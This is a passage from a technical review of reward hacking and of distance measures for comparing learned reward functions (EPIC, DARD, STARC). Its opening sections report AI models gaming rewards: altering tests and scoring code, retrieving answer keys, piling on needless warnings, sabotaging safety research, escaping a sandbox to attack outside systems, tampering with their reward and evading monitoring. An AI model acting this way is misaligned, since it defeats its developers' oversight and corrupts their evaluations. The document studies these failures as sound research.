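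*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more favourable result. The gold judge was a larger language model, gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking. Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters also reached almost the highest possible training reward, but their gold scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. The researchers took this pattern as a sign that the policies had discovered effective strategies for earning reward.

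A high gold score is limited evidence of quality here because the gold judge is also a language model and may share weaknesses with the smaller judges. A strategy that exploits one could therefore exploit the other. Ruling this out would require a different kind of check, such as human ratings.

### A learned reward in production

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers a case that OpenAI has described. A reward model used to train OpenAI's products gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures than to comparable responses that did not. Models trained on it learned to mention such creatures, and the behaviour spread when OpenAI fine-tuned new models on their outputs.

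The damage was slight, but the mechanism was the same as in the gold-model experiments. Comparing scores for similar responses with and without goblins would have exposed the error before training, but only if someone had thought to test for it.

Anthropic found a comparable problem in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that the model raised its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling up warnings and qualifications. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environment. Honesty in free text is hard to score without a learned judge, so this case is probably closer to the goblins than to a faulty unit test.

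### Frontier models and flawed tests

Most recent reports of reward hacking in frontier models involve scoring programs, not learned rewards. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on software and AI research tasks without doing the work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had tested the tasks on people and language-model agents to make cheating hard. Even so, some models altered the tests or the scoring code, and others found an answer that the scorer used to check submissions.

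When METR asked the models about such strategies, the models disavowed them. Their answers also showed an understanding that users would not want these strategies, so the models had not simply misunderstood the tasks. Clearer instructions did not necessarily help either. In METR results that MIRI reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original prompt and 95 percent when the prompt asked for only methods the designer likely intended.

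A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements, the *50% time horizon*, almost unusable. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to estimate it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

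| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Based on other benchmark results, METR believed that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of competing models.

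A developer who used raw test-suite scores to choose which model to release would be optimising a proxy in the same way as best-of-n sampling, and could end up choosing the model that cheats best. This is true even though the test suite is not a learned reward and METR did not train the model on it. Human review of the attempts corrected for cheating here, but that depends on detecting it. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less openly, since they might have learned to evade detection.

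### Misbehaviour learned from loopholes

Exploiting a reward may also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In a study published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in programming environments from Anthropic's production training. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined criminals. The researchers found that it sabotaged safety research in 12 percent of trials.

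Ordinary safety training on chat conversations fixed the model's behaviour in chat but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model in its training prompt that exploiting the reward was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour.

The Anthropic study doesn't measure how often a model would find the loopholes unaided, because the researchers gave the model information about cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute followed it up outside Anthropic's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and released their code and models. As the title suggests, they found some emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

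In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month to review them. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that more than 10 percent of the environments had problems, including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings. According to Xataka, human reviewers had dismissed some genuine warnings as false alarms.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable, to find out what such faults could do. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never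 made an unauthorised attack.

The model misbehaved mostly on tasks with a visible grader or a score to gain. Elsewhere it appeared aligned, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) points out that the model would refuse an ordinary user's harmful request but could comply if the prompt presented it as a graded task. This makes the problem hard to find by watching behaviour, and one of the researchers says normal alignment tests barely revealed it.

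The experiment used the worst environments Anthropic could find, so it shows what heavy exposure to loopholes can do, not what typical training produces. Anthropic's released models did not behave this way in the same tests. Comparing a learned reward with the true one would not have found a broken task or a faulty setting.

The results are relevant to learned rewards because a grader can be a reward model. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Training versions of several frontier models already reason explicitly about what their grader rewards, without special prompting. A policy that does this might search for a reward model's errors instead of finding them by trial and error. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold in this situation.

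## EPIC: comparing rewards without training a policy

Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does, much as in the experiments described so far. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. In 2020 they proposed comparing reward functions directly, using a distance called equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC). They believed EPIC was the first method to quantify the quality of a reward function without training a policy.

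### What the rollout method gets wrong

The rollout method can lead designers to reject a good reward function. A function that gives a reward only at the exit of a large maze may express exactly what the designers want, but an agent that never finds the exit during training has nothing to learn from. The policy then behaves badly, and watching it doesn't reveal whether the reward function or the training algorithm is at fault.

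It can also accept a bad reward that happens to produce the right behaviour in the test environment, as with the agent that confused the user's second and third choices.

A small grid world with two reward functions, Path and Cliff, shows the same problem. When every move goes as intended, both have the same optimal policy, which follows the middle row. When the agent can slip, the optimal policy under Cliff follows the top row instead, incurring a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling off a cliff, which carries a penalty of 4. Someone who tested the two rewards only in the grid without slipping could conclude that they were equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

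### Removing the shaping

EPIC first replaces each reward function with a version from which potential shaping has disappeared. Choose a distribution over states and another over actions. Let X and Y be two states drawn independently from the first, and A an action drawn from the second. The canonical reward is

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γE[R(s′,A,X)] − E[R(s,A,X)] − γE[R(Y,A,X)].

The second term adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state s′, the third subtracts the average reward for leaving the old state s, and the last subtracts a constant.

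To see why shaping cancels, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step, and let m be the average potential of a randomly drawn state. The four terms then change as follows:

1. R(s,a,s′) changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
2. γE[R(s′,A,X)] changes by γ²m − γΦ(s′), which cancels the potential of the new state.
3. −E[R(s,A,X)] changes by Φ(s) − γm, which cancels the potential of the old state.
4. −γE[R(Y,A,X)] changes by γm − γ²m, which cancels what is left.

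The last step works because X and Y come from the same distribution and so have the same average potential.

The formula doesn't use the environment's transition function. It pairs states at random, so it also evaluates the reward on steps that the environment may not allow, such as a jump from one side of a maze to the other. Gleave and colleagues want this, because an impossible step may become possible in deployment. (Later distances, DARD and STARC, use the environment's dynamics instead.)

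### From correlation to distance

The second stage draws transitions from a *coverage distribution*, which determines where the comparison takes place, and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on them. The EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't affect the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 when the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are exactly opposed. Because of the square root, even a high correlation leaves a noticeable distance, such as 0.07 for a correlation of 0.99 and 0.22 for 0.9.

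In the two-state environment, Euclidean distance put R₃ (R₁ multiplied by −0.1) closer to R₁ than R₂ (R₁ with shaping). To compute EPIC, let both states be equally likely and let the reward depend only on the two states, not on the action. Under R₂, the average reward for leaving state 0 is 1.5, the average for leaving state 1 is −2.5 and the overall average is −0.5. The reward of 3 for moving from 0 to 1 therefore becomes

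3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5.

The table gives all the canonical rewards, including those of R₄, which equals R₁ except for a penalty of 10 for moving from state 1 to state 0.

| Reward | Stay in 0 | Move from 0 to 1 | Move from 1 to 0 | Stay in 1 | Distance from R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R₂ | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R₃ | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1 |
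| R₄ | 0.75 | −0.75 | −4.25 | 4.25 | 0.46 |

R₁ and R₂ become identical, and R₃ is at the maximum distance from them. R₄ has the same best policy as R₁, so the distance of 0.46 between them comes from differences in the rewards they assign to behaviour that a perfectly trained agent never shows.

For larger problems, Gleave and colleagues estimate the distance from samples. They draw one batch of transitions for the correlation and a second batch of states and actions for the averages in the canonical reward.

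### How much regret a small distance allows

Suppose a policy is optimal for a learned reward whose EPIC distance from the true reward R is D. Gleave and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment,

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K measures how well that distribution covers the transitions that optimal policies make. No transition can be more than K times as likely under either reward's optimal policy, at any time step, as it is under the coverage distribution. Like the earlier bound based on test error, this bound gives no guarantee if the distribution leaves out a transition that either policy makes.

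The factor of 16 comes from three steps. Canonicalising both reward functions and dividing each by its root-mean-square size gives two standardised functions whose root-mean-square difference is 2D, so their average absolute difference is at most 2D. The argument that limits regret to twice the coverage ratio times the average error then gives a regret of at most 4KD/(1 − γ) on the standardised scale. Returning to the original scale multiplies this by the size of the canonical true reward, which is at most 4‖R‖ because it combines four terms that are each no larger than ‖R‖.

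The bound is loose even in the two-state environment. With uniform coverage of the four possible transitions, K is 4 and the bound is about 90D. From state 0, the best value under R₁ is 2 and the worst is 0, so regret cannot exceed 2. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.022, which requires a correlation above 0.999. A reward function that gives 1 for moving from state 0 to state 1 and 0 for every other transition has a distance of 0.53 from R₁, so the bound is about 48, while the actual regret is 0.67.

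Larger environments make this worse. Uniform coverage of every conceivable transition guarantees only that K is at most the number of transitions, which is 40,000 for a grid of 100 squares with four actions. Most of those transitions are impossible if the agent moves one square at a time. Restricting coverage to the 400 or so that can happen would cut K a hundredfold, and Gleave and colleagues recommend covering plausible transitions broadly and leaving out the rest. However, Skalse and colleagues point out that some of EPIC's theory fails if the two stages use different distributions. Restricting coverage makes the distributions differ, because the canonicalisation still draws its states independently.

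The theorem's guarantee covers environments that nobody has tried, because it holds for any transition function for which K is finite. Rollouts measure regret only in the environments where they are run. A large distance need not mean a large regret, however. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, all policies earn the same and errors in the reward cause no regret.

### Two simpler distances

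Since agents maximise return, an obvious alternative is to collect some episodes, compute the return of each under both reward functions and correlate the two sets of returns. Gleave and colleagues call this episode return correlation (ERC) and convert the correlation into a distance with the same formula as EPIC.

ERC ignores shaping only if every run starts in the same state. Shaping lowers the return of a run by the potential of its starting state, which is harmless when that potential is the same for all runs. Consider four runs in the two-state environment, two from each state, in which the agent either stays put or alternates forever:

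| Run | Return under R₁ | Return under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate from 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Stay in 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Alternate from 1 | 0.67 | −3.33 |

The two columns have a correlation of about −0.08, so the ERC distance between these equivalent functions is 0.74. Different choices of potentials can move that distance almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

The other baseline, nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC), searches the functions equivalent to the first reward for the one closest to the second. Searching both classes at once would give every pair a distance of 0, because scaling can shrink any reward function to almost zero. NPEC therefore fixes the second function and divides the result by that function's distance from zero.

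As a result, the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. Suppose an undiscounted environment has two states, and the agent never leaves the one it starts in. The rewards in the two states are 0 and 2 under A, and 1 and 1 under B. If we measure differences between rewards by their average absolute value, the NPEC distance is 0.5 from A to B and 1 from B to A. Except in small problems, finding the nearest function also requires gradient descent on a neural network, which may not reach it.

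Gleave and colleagues tried all three distances on PointMass, in which an agent on a line tries to reach the origin. One reward function gave reward only near the origin, and another was a shaped version of it. The EPIC distance between these equivalent rewards was less than 0.001, while the NPEC distance was 0.58 and the ERC distance was 0.56. The next table shows the computation needed for 25 comparisons among five such rewards on one desktop processor. The figure for policy training is an estimate for three runs per reward.

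| Method | Time | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, fewer samples | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| EPIC | 1.9 hours | 0.006 |
| Policy training | 4.1 hours | |
| NPEC | 8.3 hours | 0.316 |

EPIC's speed depends on how quickly the reward functions can be evaluated. The quick version made about 17 million evaluations and the full version about a billion, so a large neural reward model would reduce EPIC's speed advantage.

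ERC did better than EPIC in one respect. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the EPIC distance between any running reward and any backflipping reward was about 0.71, as if they were unrelated. The ERC distance was smaller when both rewards favored movement in the same direction.

### Learned rewards in a maze

The main test used PointMaze, where an agent steers a point around a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four reward functions from data they generated with the true reward. They fitted one network directly to true reward values and another to comparisons between short runs. The other two rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from demonstrations. One of these rewards depended on the state alone, and the other on the state and action.

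The researchers measured each reward's distance from the true one, using transitions from a policy that acted at random, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved so that the old policies would run into it. The last two columns give the average true return over nine training runs, and values closer to zero are better. The final row is a reward they wrote by hand.

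| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Direct fit | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
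| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small EPIC distance corresponded to a good policy in both mazes, and the ranking by distance was the same under all three coverage distributions. The baselines were much less stable. The NPEC distance of the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times that of the comparison reward under random coverage, but only about twice as large under expert coverage.

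With only four rewards, in two groups with a wide gap between them, we can't tell at what distance performance starts to drop. The researchers also found that distance and regret moved closely together while each reward was being learned, which adds some evidence about the gap.

Both faults of the rollout method show up in this experiment. AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward, and in the original maze these policies earned −5.43 and −5.05, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. Anyone who judged the two AIRL rewards by these policies would have accepted them, yet new policies trained on the finished rewards failed badly. In the changed maze, policies trained on the true reward earned less true reward than those trained on the comparison reward, and the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. The rollout method would therefore have rated the true reward below an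 approximation of it.

### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat their own method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the real goal. That state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall. An agent acting at random rarely reaches it, and an expert heading for the goal is even less likely to.

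Under random coverage, Mirage is 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any of the four learned rewards. Under expert coverage, its distance is 0.00005, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. A developer who relied on either figure would choose Mirage, yet policies trained on it earned about −30 in both mazes, as little as those trained on the worst learned reward.

The error shows up in runs of the mixture, which switches between the expert and random policies with a probability of 5 percent at each step, so the expert often takes the agent around the wall before the random policy makes it stray from the goal. On these runs the EPIC distance rises to 0.397, close to that of the state-only AIRL reward, which also produced failing policies.

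The one warning sign under random coverage was the wide 95 percent confidence interval for Mirage, which ran from about 0.003 to 0.035. The interval for the direct fit was less than 0.001 wide. A few rare visits to the mirage probably account for most of the estimated distance, so the result depends on how many of them a sample contains. Expert coverage gave no such warning, because the upper end of the interval was only 0.00009.

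Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately poor coverage distributions, and Mirage's distance stayed below 0.05 under all of them. One confined the agent to a tiny square that didn't include the goal. Under that distribution, the directly fitted reward, which trains good policies, had a distance of 0.705, while Mirage's was 0.00003. Another drew states and next states independently from a bell curve. It was very broad, but most of its samples were impossible jumps, and Mirage's distance was 0.00006. The samples therefore have to reach the places a policy could actually go, which a broad distribution doesn't guarantee.

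An error in a language model's reward can stay hidden in the same way. In the example with one overrated answer among 1,000, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards is 0.81 on the full set, which is high enough to reveal the problem clearly. But a sample of 100 answers would probably miss the overrated one, and the two rewards agree perfectly on all the others.

Gleave and colleagues conclude that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, can predict only from the transitions it has tested. EPIC and the rollout method test different transitions, which is a good reason to use both. Training a policy on Mirage revealed the fault, presumably because the policy was trained to maximize reward and so reached the mirage, whereas EPIC with poor coverage missed it. The rollout method would have missed the fault in a maze where a wall sealed off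 the mirage, and the fault would have appeared only when someone removed the wall. Gleave and colleagues encourage researchers to report EPIC alongside policy results.

The successful mixture also depended on an expert policy that the researchers had trained on the true reward. A developer without the true reward would need another source of competent behaviour, such as human demonstrations. Even then, the mixture could miss states that a trained policy might reach.

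### Missing transitions

Poor coverage can also make equivalent rewards look different. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) considers data where the reward is known only for recorded transitions. The averages in the canonical reward are then incomplete, so the shaping no longer cancels.

Suppose the data for the two-state environment lack the move from state 1 to state 0, and we compute the averages from the other three transitions. The distance between R₁ and R₂ rises from 0 to about 0.25, which is almost the distance between Path and Cliff, although R₁ and R₂ are still equivalent. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a distance with extra averaging terms that make it less sensitive to such gaps. They report that, across several domains, it was better than EPIC at identifying which rewards came from the same agent. Their distance still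 can't detect an error on a transition that is missing from the data.

### A stand-in for the true reward

EPIC requires a second reward function for comparison, which in some applications is already known. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses EPIC to compare hand-written rewards for reaching a goal with rewards computed by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. These rewards depend only on the state reached, so canonicalisation just subtracts the average and EPIC reduces to the correlation of the raw rewards.

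In *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) used EPIC to choose among skills that a simulated robot arm had already learned. Each skill had its own learned reward, and they picked the skill whose reward was closest to the known reward for a new task, without trying any skill in the environment. On a pushing task, the best version of this method scored 80.2, compared with 75.4 for the best method that tried skills in the environment. On a reaching task, it scored 95.9, compared with 97.3 for trying ten evenly spaced skills.

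Often the true reward exists only as the judgement of people whose time is expensive. A property of EPIC can then reduce the cost. EPIC is a pseudometric, which means that it is symmetric, allows a distance of zero between different but equivalent functions, and obeys the triangle inequality: going from one function to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. A benchmark's creators could therefore pay once for enough judgements to fit a stand-in reward P within some distance ε of the true reward R. For any learned reward R̂,

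D(R̂, R) ≤ D(R̂, P) + ε.

If the stand-in reward P is within ε = 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward at distance 0.10 from P is at most 0.15 from the true reward. If two learned rewards' distances from P differ by more than 2ε, the one closer to P is also closer to the true reward. Each new learned reward only has to be compared with P, which takes little compute.

Making ε small is difficult. A stand-in whose canonical reward has a correlation of 0.9 with the true one still has an ε of 0.22, so even a learned reward identical to the stand-in could be that far from the true reward. Reducing ε to 0.05 requires a correlation of 0.995. All three distances must also use the same distributions, so if some state is rare in those distributions, ε can be small even though the stand-in is badly wrong there. A learned reward that makes the same mistake would then pass the comparison.

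## DARD and STARC: distances that use the environment's dynamics

EPIC pairs states at random, so it evaluates rewards on many transitions that can't happen in the environment. The rewards on those transitions never affect a policy's value there, but they can dominate the distance. Two later methods, DARD and STARC, use the environment's transition function to reduce or remove the influence of these rewards.

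### How impossible transitions mislead EPIC

The two-state environment has two actions, "go to 0" and "go to 1", which always succeed. Four of the eight combinations of state, action and next state are therefore impossible, such as choosing "go to 1" and ending up in state 0. Let R₅ equal R₁ on the possible transitions and let R₆ equal −R₁ on them. Let both equal 10 on the impossible transitions.

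| Transition | R₁ | R₅ | R₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible, to state 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, to state 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Impossible, to state 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Impossible, to state 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

No agent can collect the 10, so R₅ orders policies exactly as R₁ does, and R₆ reverses that order. If EPIC draws the state, action and next state independently and uniformly, the average reward for leaving any state is 0.5 under R₁, 5.25 under R₅ and 4.75 under R₆, so canonicalisation just subtracts these averages. The correlation between R₁ and R₅ is about 0.05, which gives these equivalent rewards a distance of 0.69, almost the same as for unrelated rewards. R₅ and R₆ have a correlation of about 0.99 and a distance of 0.07, although they rank every pair of policies that differ in value in opposite orders.

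Replacing the 10 with 100 reduces the second distance to 0.007, yet the best policy under R₆ is still the worst under R₅. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment, two rewards can have an EPIC distance as close to zero as we like and still produce the largest possible regret.

This doesn't contradict EPIC's regret bound, because that bound also grows with the size of the true reward, which includes rewards on impossible transitions. Going from 10 to 100 makes R₅ about ten times larger and its distance from R₆ about ten times smaller, so the bound stays the same. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should instead be compared with the difference in value between the best and worst policies, since a loss of 2 is serious if that difference is only 2.

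EPIC can also assign a positive distance to rewards that agree in every environment. For example, the two lever-pulling rewards that swap the values 1 and 0.5 have an EPIC distance of about 0.40 when there are two states, one other action, uniform sampling and a discount factor of 0.5. A large EPIC distance therefore doesn't prove that replacing one reward with the other would do harm.

Computing the correlation only on possible transitions is a partial remedy. The distance between R₁ and R₅ then falls to 0, and the distance between R₅ and R₆ rises to 1, as it should. But this works only because the impossible transitions have the same rewards in both states. Let R₇ equal R₁ except that it gives a reward of 10 for impossible transitions out of state 0. The average reward is now 5.25 for leaving state 0 and 0.5 for leaving state 1. Canonicalisation uses these averages to adjust the rewards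 of possible transitions too, so the distance between R₁ and R₇ is about 0.80 even when the correlation is computed only on possible transitions. Correcting this distance requires changing the canonicalisation itself.

### DARD

The problem is worse for learned rewards, because a network's output is unreliable on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, which never appear in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposes the dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD), which evaluates rewards on transitions that are possible or nearly possible.

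DARD needs a model of the environment that predicts the next state from a state and an action. Let S′ be a state the agent could reach from s by taking a random action, and S″ a state it could reach from s′ in the same way. The canonical reward is

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γE[R(s′,A,S″)] − E[R(s,A,S′)] − γE[R(S′,A,S″)].

The formula has the same four terms as EPIC's, but it averages over states near s and s′ instead of over all states. Shaping still cancels, much as in EPIC, because the remaining potentials of S′ and S″ each appear twice with opposite signs. DARD then, as EPIC does, converts the correlation of the canonical rewards into a distance.

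In the two-state environment, with coverage restricted to possible transitions, DARD correctly puts R₁, R₂, R₅ and R₇ at distance 0 from one another and R₆ at distance 1 from them. But the last term can still include impossible transitions, because S″ is a state the agent could reach from s′, and the agent may be unable to reach it from S′. Suppose a robot moves one square at a time along a corridor. For a move from square 3 to square 4, S′ can be 2 or 4 and S″ can be 3 or 5, so the last term includes a jump from 2 to 5. Drawing S″ from the states reachable from S′ would avoid the jump, but shaping would no longer cancel.

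Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD with EPIC in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers to a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. They fitted one network to reward values and another to comparisons between clips. They also hand-wrote a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on all others. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from a random policy, and the average true return of policies trained on each reward. All figures are averages over five runs.

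| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Direct fit | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Direct fit, random pairs | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
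| Comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

EPIC puts the directly fitted reward far from the true one in Bouncing Balls, although policies trained on that reward perform well. This happens because EPIC evaluates the reward on randomly paired actions and next states, which differ from its training data. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on such pairs (the "random pairs" row), the EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014. In Reacher, EPIC ranks the reward learned from comparisons ahead of the direct fit, although policies trained on the comparison-based reward earned less than half as much.

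DARD ranks these two rewards correctly, but its distances are hard to interpret on their own. In Reacher, the distance rises only from 0.050 to 0.064 while the return falls from 82 to 33. The Bouncing Balls test favoured DARD because the researchers gave the networks features that they expected to behave badly on impossible transitions.

In the PointMaze environment from the EPIC experiments, DARD did worse than EPIC. Under random coverage, the DARD distance between a directly fitted reward and the true reward was 0.195, compared with 0.015 for EPIC. The agent moves so little in each step that all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, so subtracting averages over them leaves mostly the network's noise. When Wulfe and colleagues made each step five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. EPIC also had an advantage because the true reward in PointMaze doesn't depend on the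 next state and the learned rewards tended not to either, so impossible next states did little harm.

DARD also depends on the accuracy of its model of the environment. Errors in the model can hide a real difference between two rewards, though they do no harm if the rewards differ only by shaping and scaling on every conceivable transition. For example, a model of road traffic might never predict a collision because collisions are rare in its training data. Two rewards that differ only on collisions could then appear equivalent, unless the transitions used for the comparison include some collisions. A milder version occurred in Reacher with expert coverage, where using a learned model reduced the distance of the comparison reward from 0.251 to 0.210. The model too often predicted that the arm was clearly outside the target, where rewards are easier to get right.

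More fundamentally, DARD has no regret bound. Skalse and colleagues point out that the canonical reward may not order policies the same way as the original, because its last term depends jointly on s and s′, and shaping cannot produce such a term. They worry that two rewards could have a small DARD distance and a large regret, though they don't give an example. Like EPIC, DARD treats rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution as different.

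### STARC in three steps

Standardised reward comparison (STARC) is a family of distances. Each member follows the same three steps:

1. *Canonicalise.* Replace each reward with a standard version, chosen so that two rewards get the same one exactly when they differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. The replacement must be linear and must itself use only those two changes, so it preserves the policy ordering.
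2. *Normalise.* Divide the result by its size, to remove the effect of positive scaling. A reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is.
3. *Measure.* Compute the distance between the two results.

Euclidean length works for both the size and the distance, and so does the sum of absolute values. The size can also be the difference in value between the best and worst policies.

For the first step, Skalse and colleagues suggest value-adjusted levelling (VAL). Choose any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s under the reward in question. The canonical reward is

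C(R)(s,a,s′) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ now has the distribution of next states that the environment produces after action a in state s. Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution, and the two value terms remove shaping. If we shape a reward with potential Φ, the policy's return from each state falls by Φ(s), which exactly offsets the change in R.

In the two-state environment, let π choose each action half the time. Under R₁, the average reward per step is 0.5 from either state, so V is 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 1 in both. Under R₂, which is R₁ with a potential of 4 in state 1, V(0) is still 1 and V(1) is 1 − 4 = −3.

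| Transition | R₁ − V(s) + γV(s′) | R₂ − V(s) + γV(s′) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in 0 | 0 − 1 + 0.5 | 0 − 1 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Move from 0 to 1 | 1 − 1 + 0.5 | 3 − 1 − 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Move from 1 to 0 | 0 − 1 + 0.5 | −4 + 3 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stay in 1 | 1 − 1 + 0.5 | −1 + 3 − 1.5 | 0.5 |

The two canonical rewards are the same, so the distance is 0. VAL averages only over next states that can occur, so it never uses the reward for an impossible transition. R₅ and R₇ therefore have the same canonical reward as R₁, and R₆ has its negative. If we use Euclidean length in both remaining steps, R₆ is at the maximum distance of 2 from the others.

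### An upper and a lower bound on regret

Skalse and colleagues ask for two properties in a distance d between a true reward R and a learned reward R̂. Suppose training moves an agent from policy π to policy π′ without lowering its value under R̂. The distance is *sound* if, for some constant U, the resulting loss always satisfies

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ U × (J_max − J_min) × d(R,R̂),

where J_max and J_min are the true values of the best and worst policies. A small distance then guarantees a small loss.

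The distance is *complete* if, for some positive constant L, there is always some such pair of policies with

J(π) − J(π′) ≥ L × (J_max − J_min) × d(R,R̂).

A large distance then guarantees that a large loss is possible. The definition also requires the distance to be zero if both rewards are trivial.

Every STARC distance is sound and complete, and it is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies the same way. The theorems assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable.

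We can see why in the polytope of visit counts, where each reward is an arrow pointing towards higher value. Up to constant factors, a STARC distance measures the angle between the two arrows, ignoring any part that doesn't affect the policy ordering. For the lower bound, we can move across a small ball inside the polytope in a direction that leaves the learned value unchanged. If the arrows point in different directions, we can choose this path so that the true value falls in proportion to the sine of the angle.

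Soundness and completeness also determine the distance up to constant factors. If d₁ is complete with constant L₁ and d₂ is sound with constant U₂, the worst loss, as a fraction of J_max − J_min, is at least L₁d₁ and at most U₂d₂. So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. If both distances are sound and complete, the same argument also bounds d₂ by a constant multiple of d₁. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no distance can substantially improve on STARC.

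That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the constants may be large. They depend on the environment, and one factor in the proof of soundness is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. A developer therefore can't tell how much return is at risk from a distance of 0.1 without also working out U. Two STARC distances can also rank a pair of learned rewards differently.

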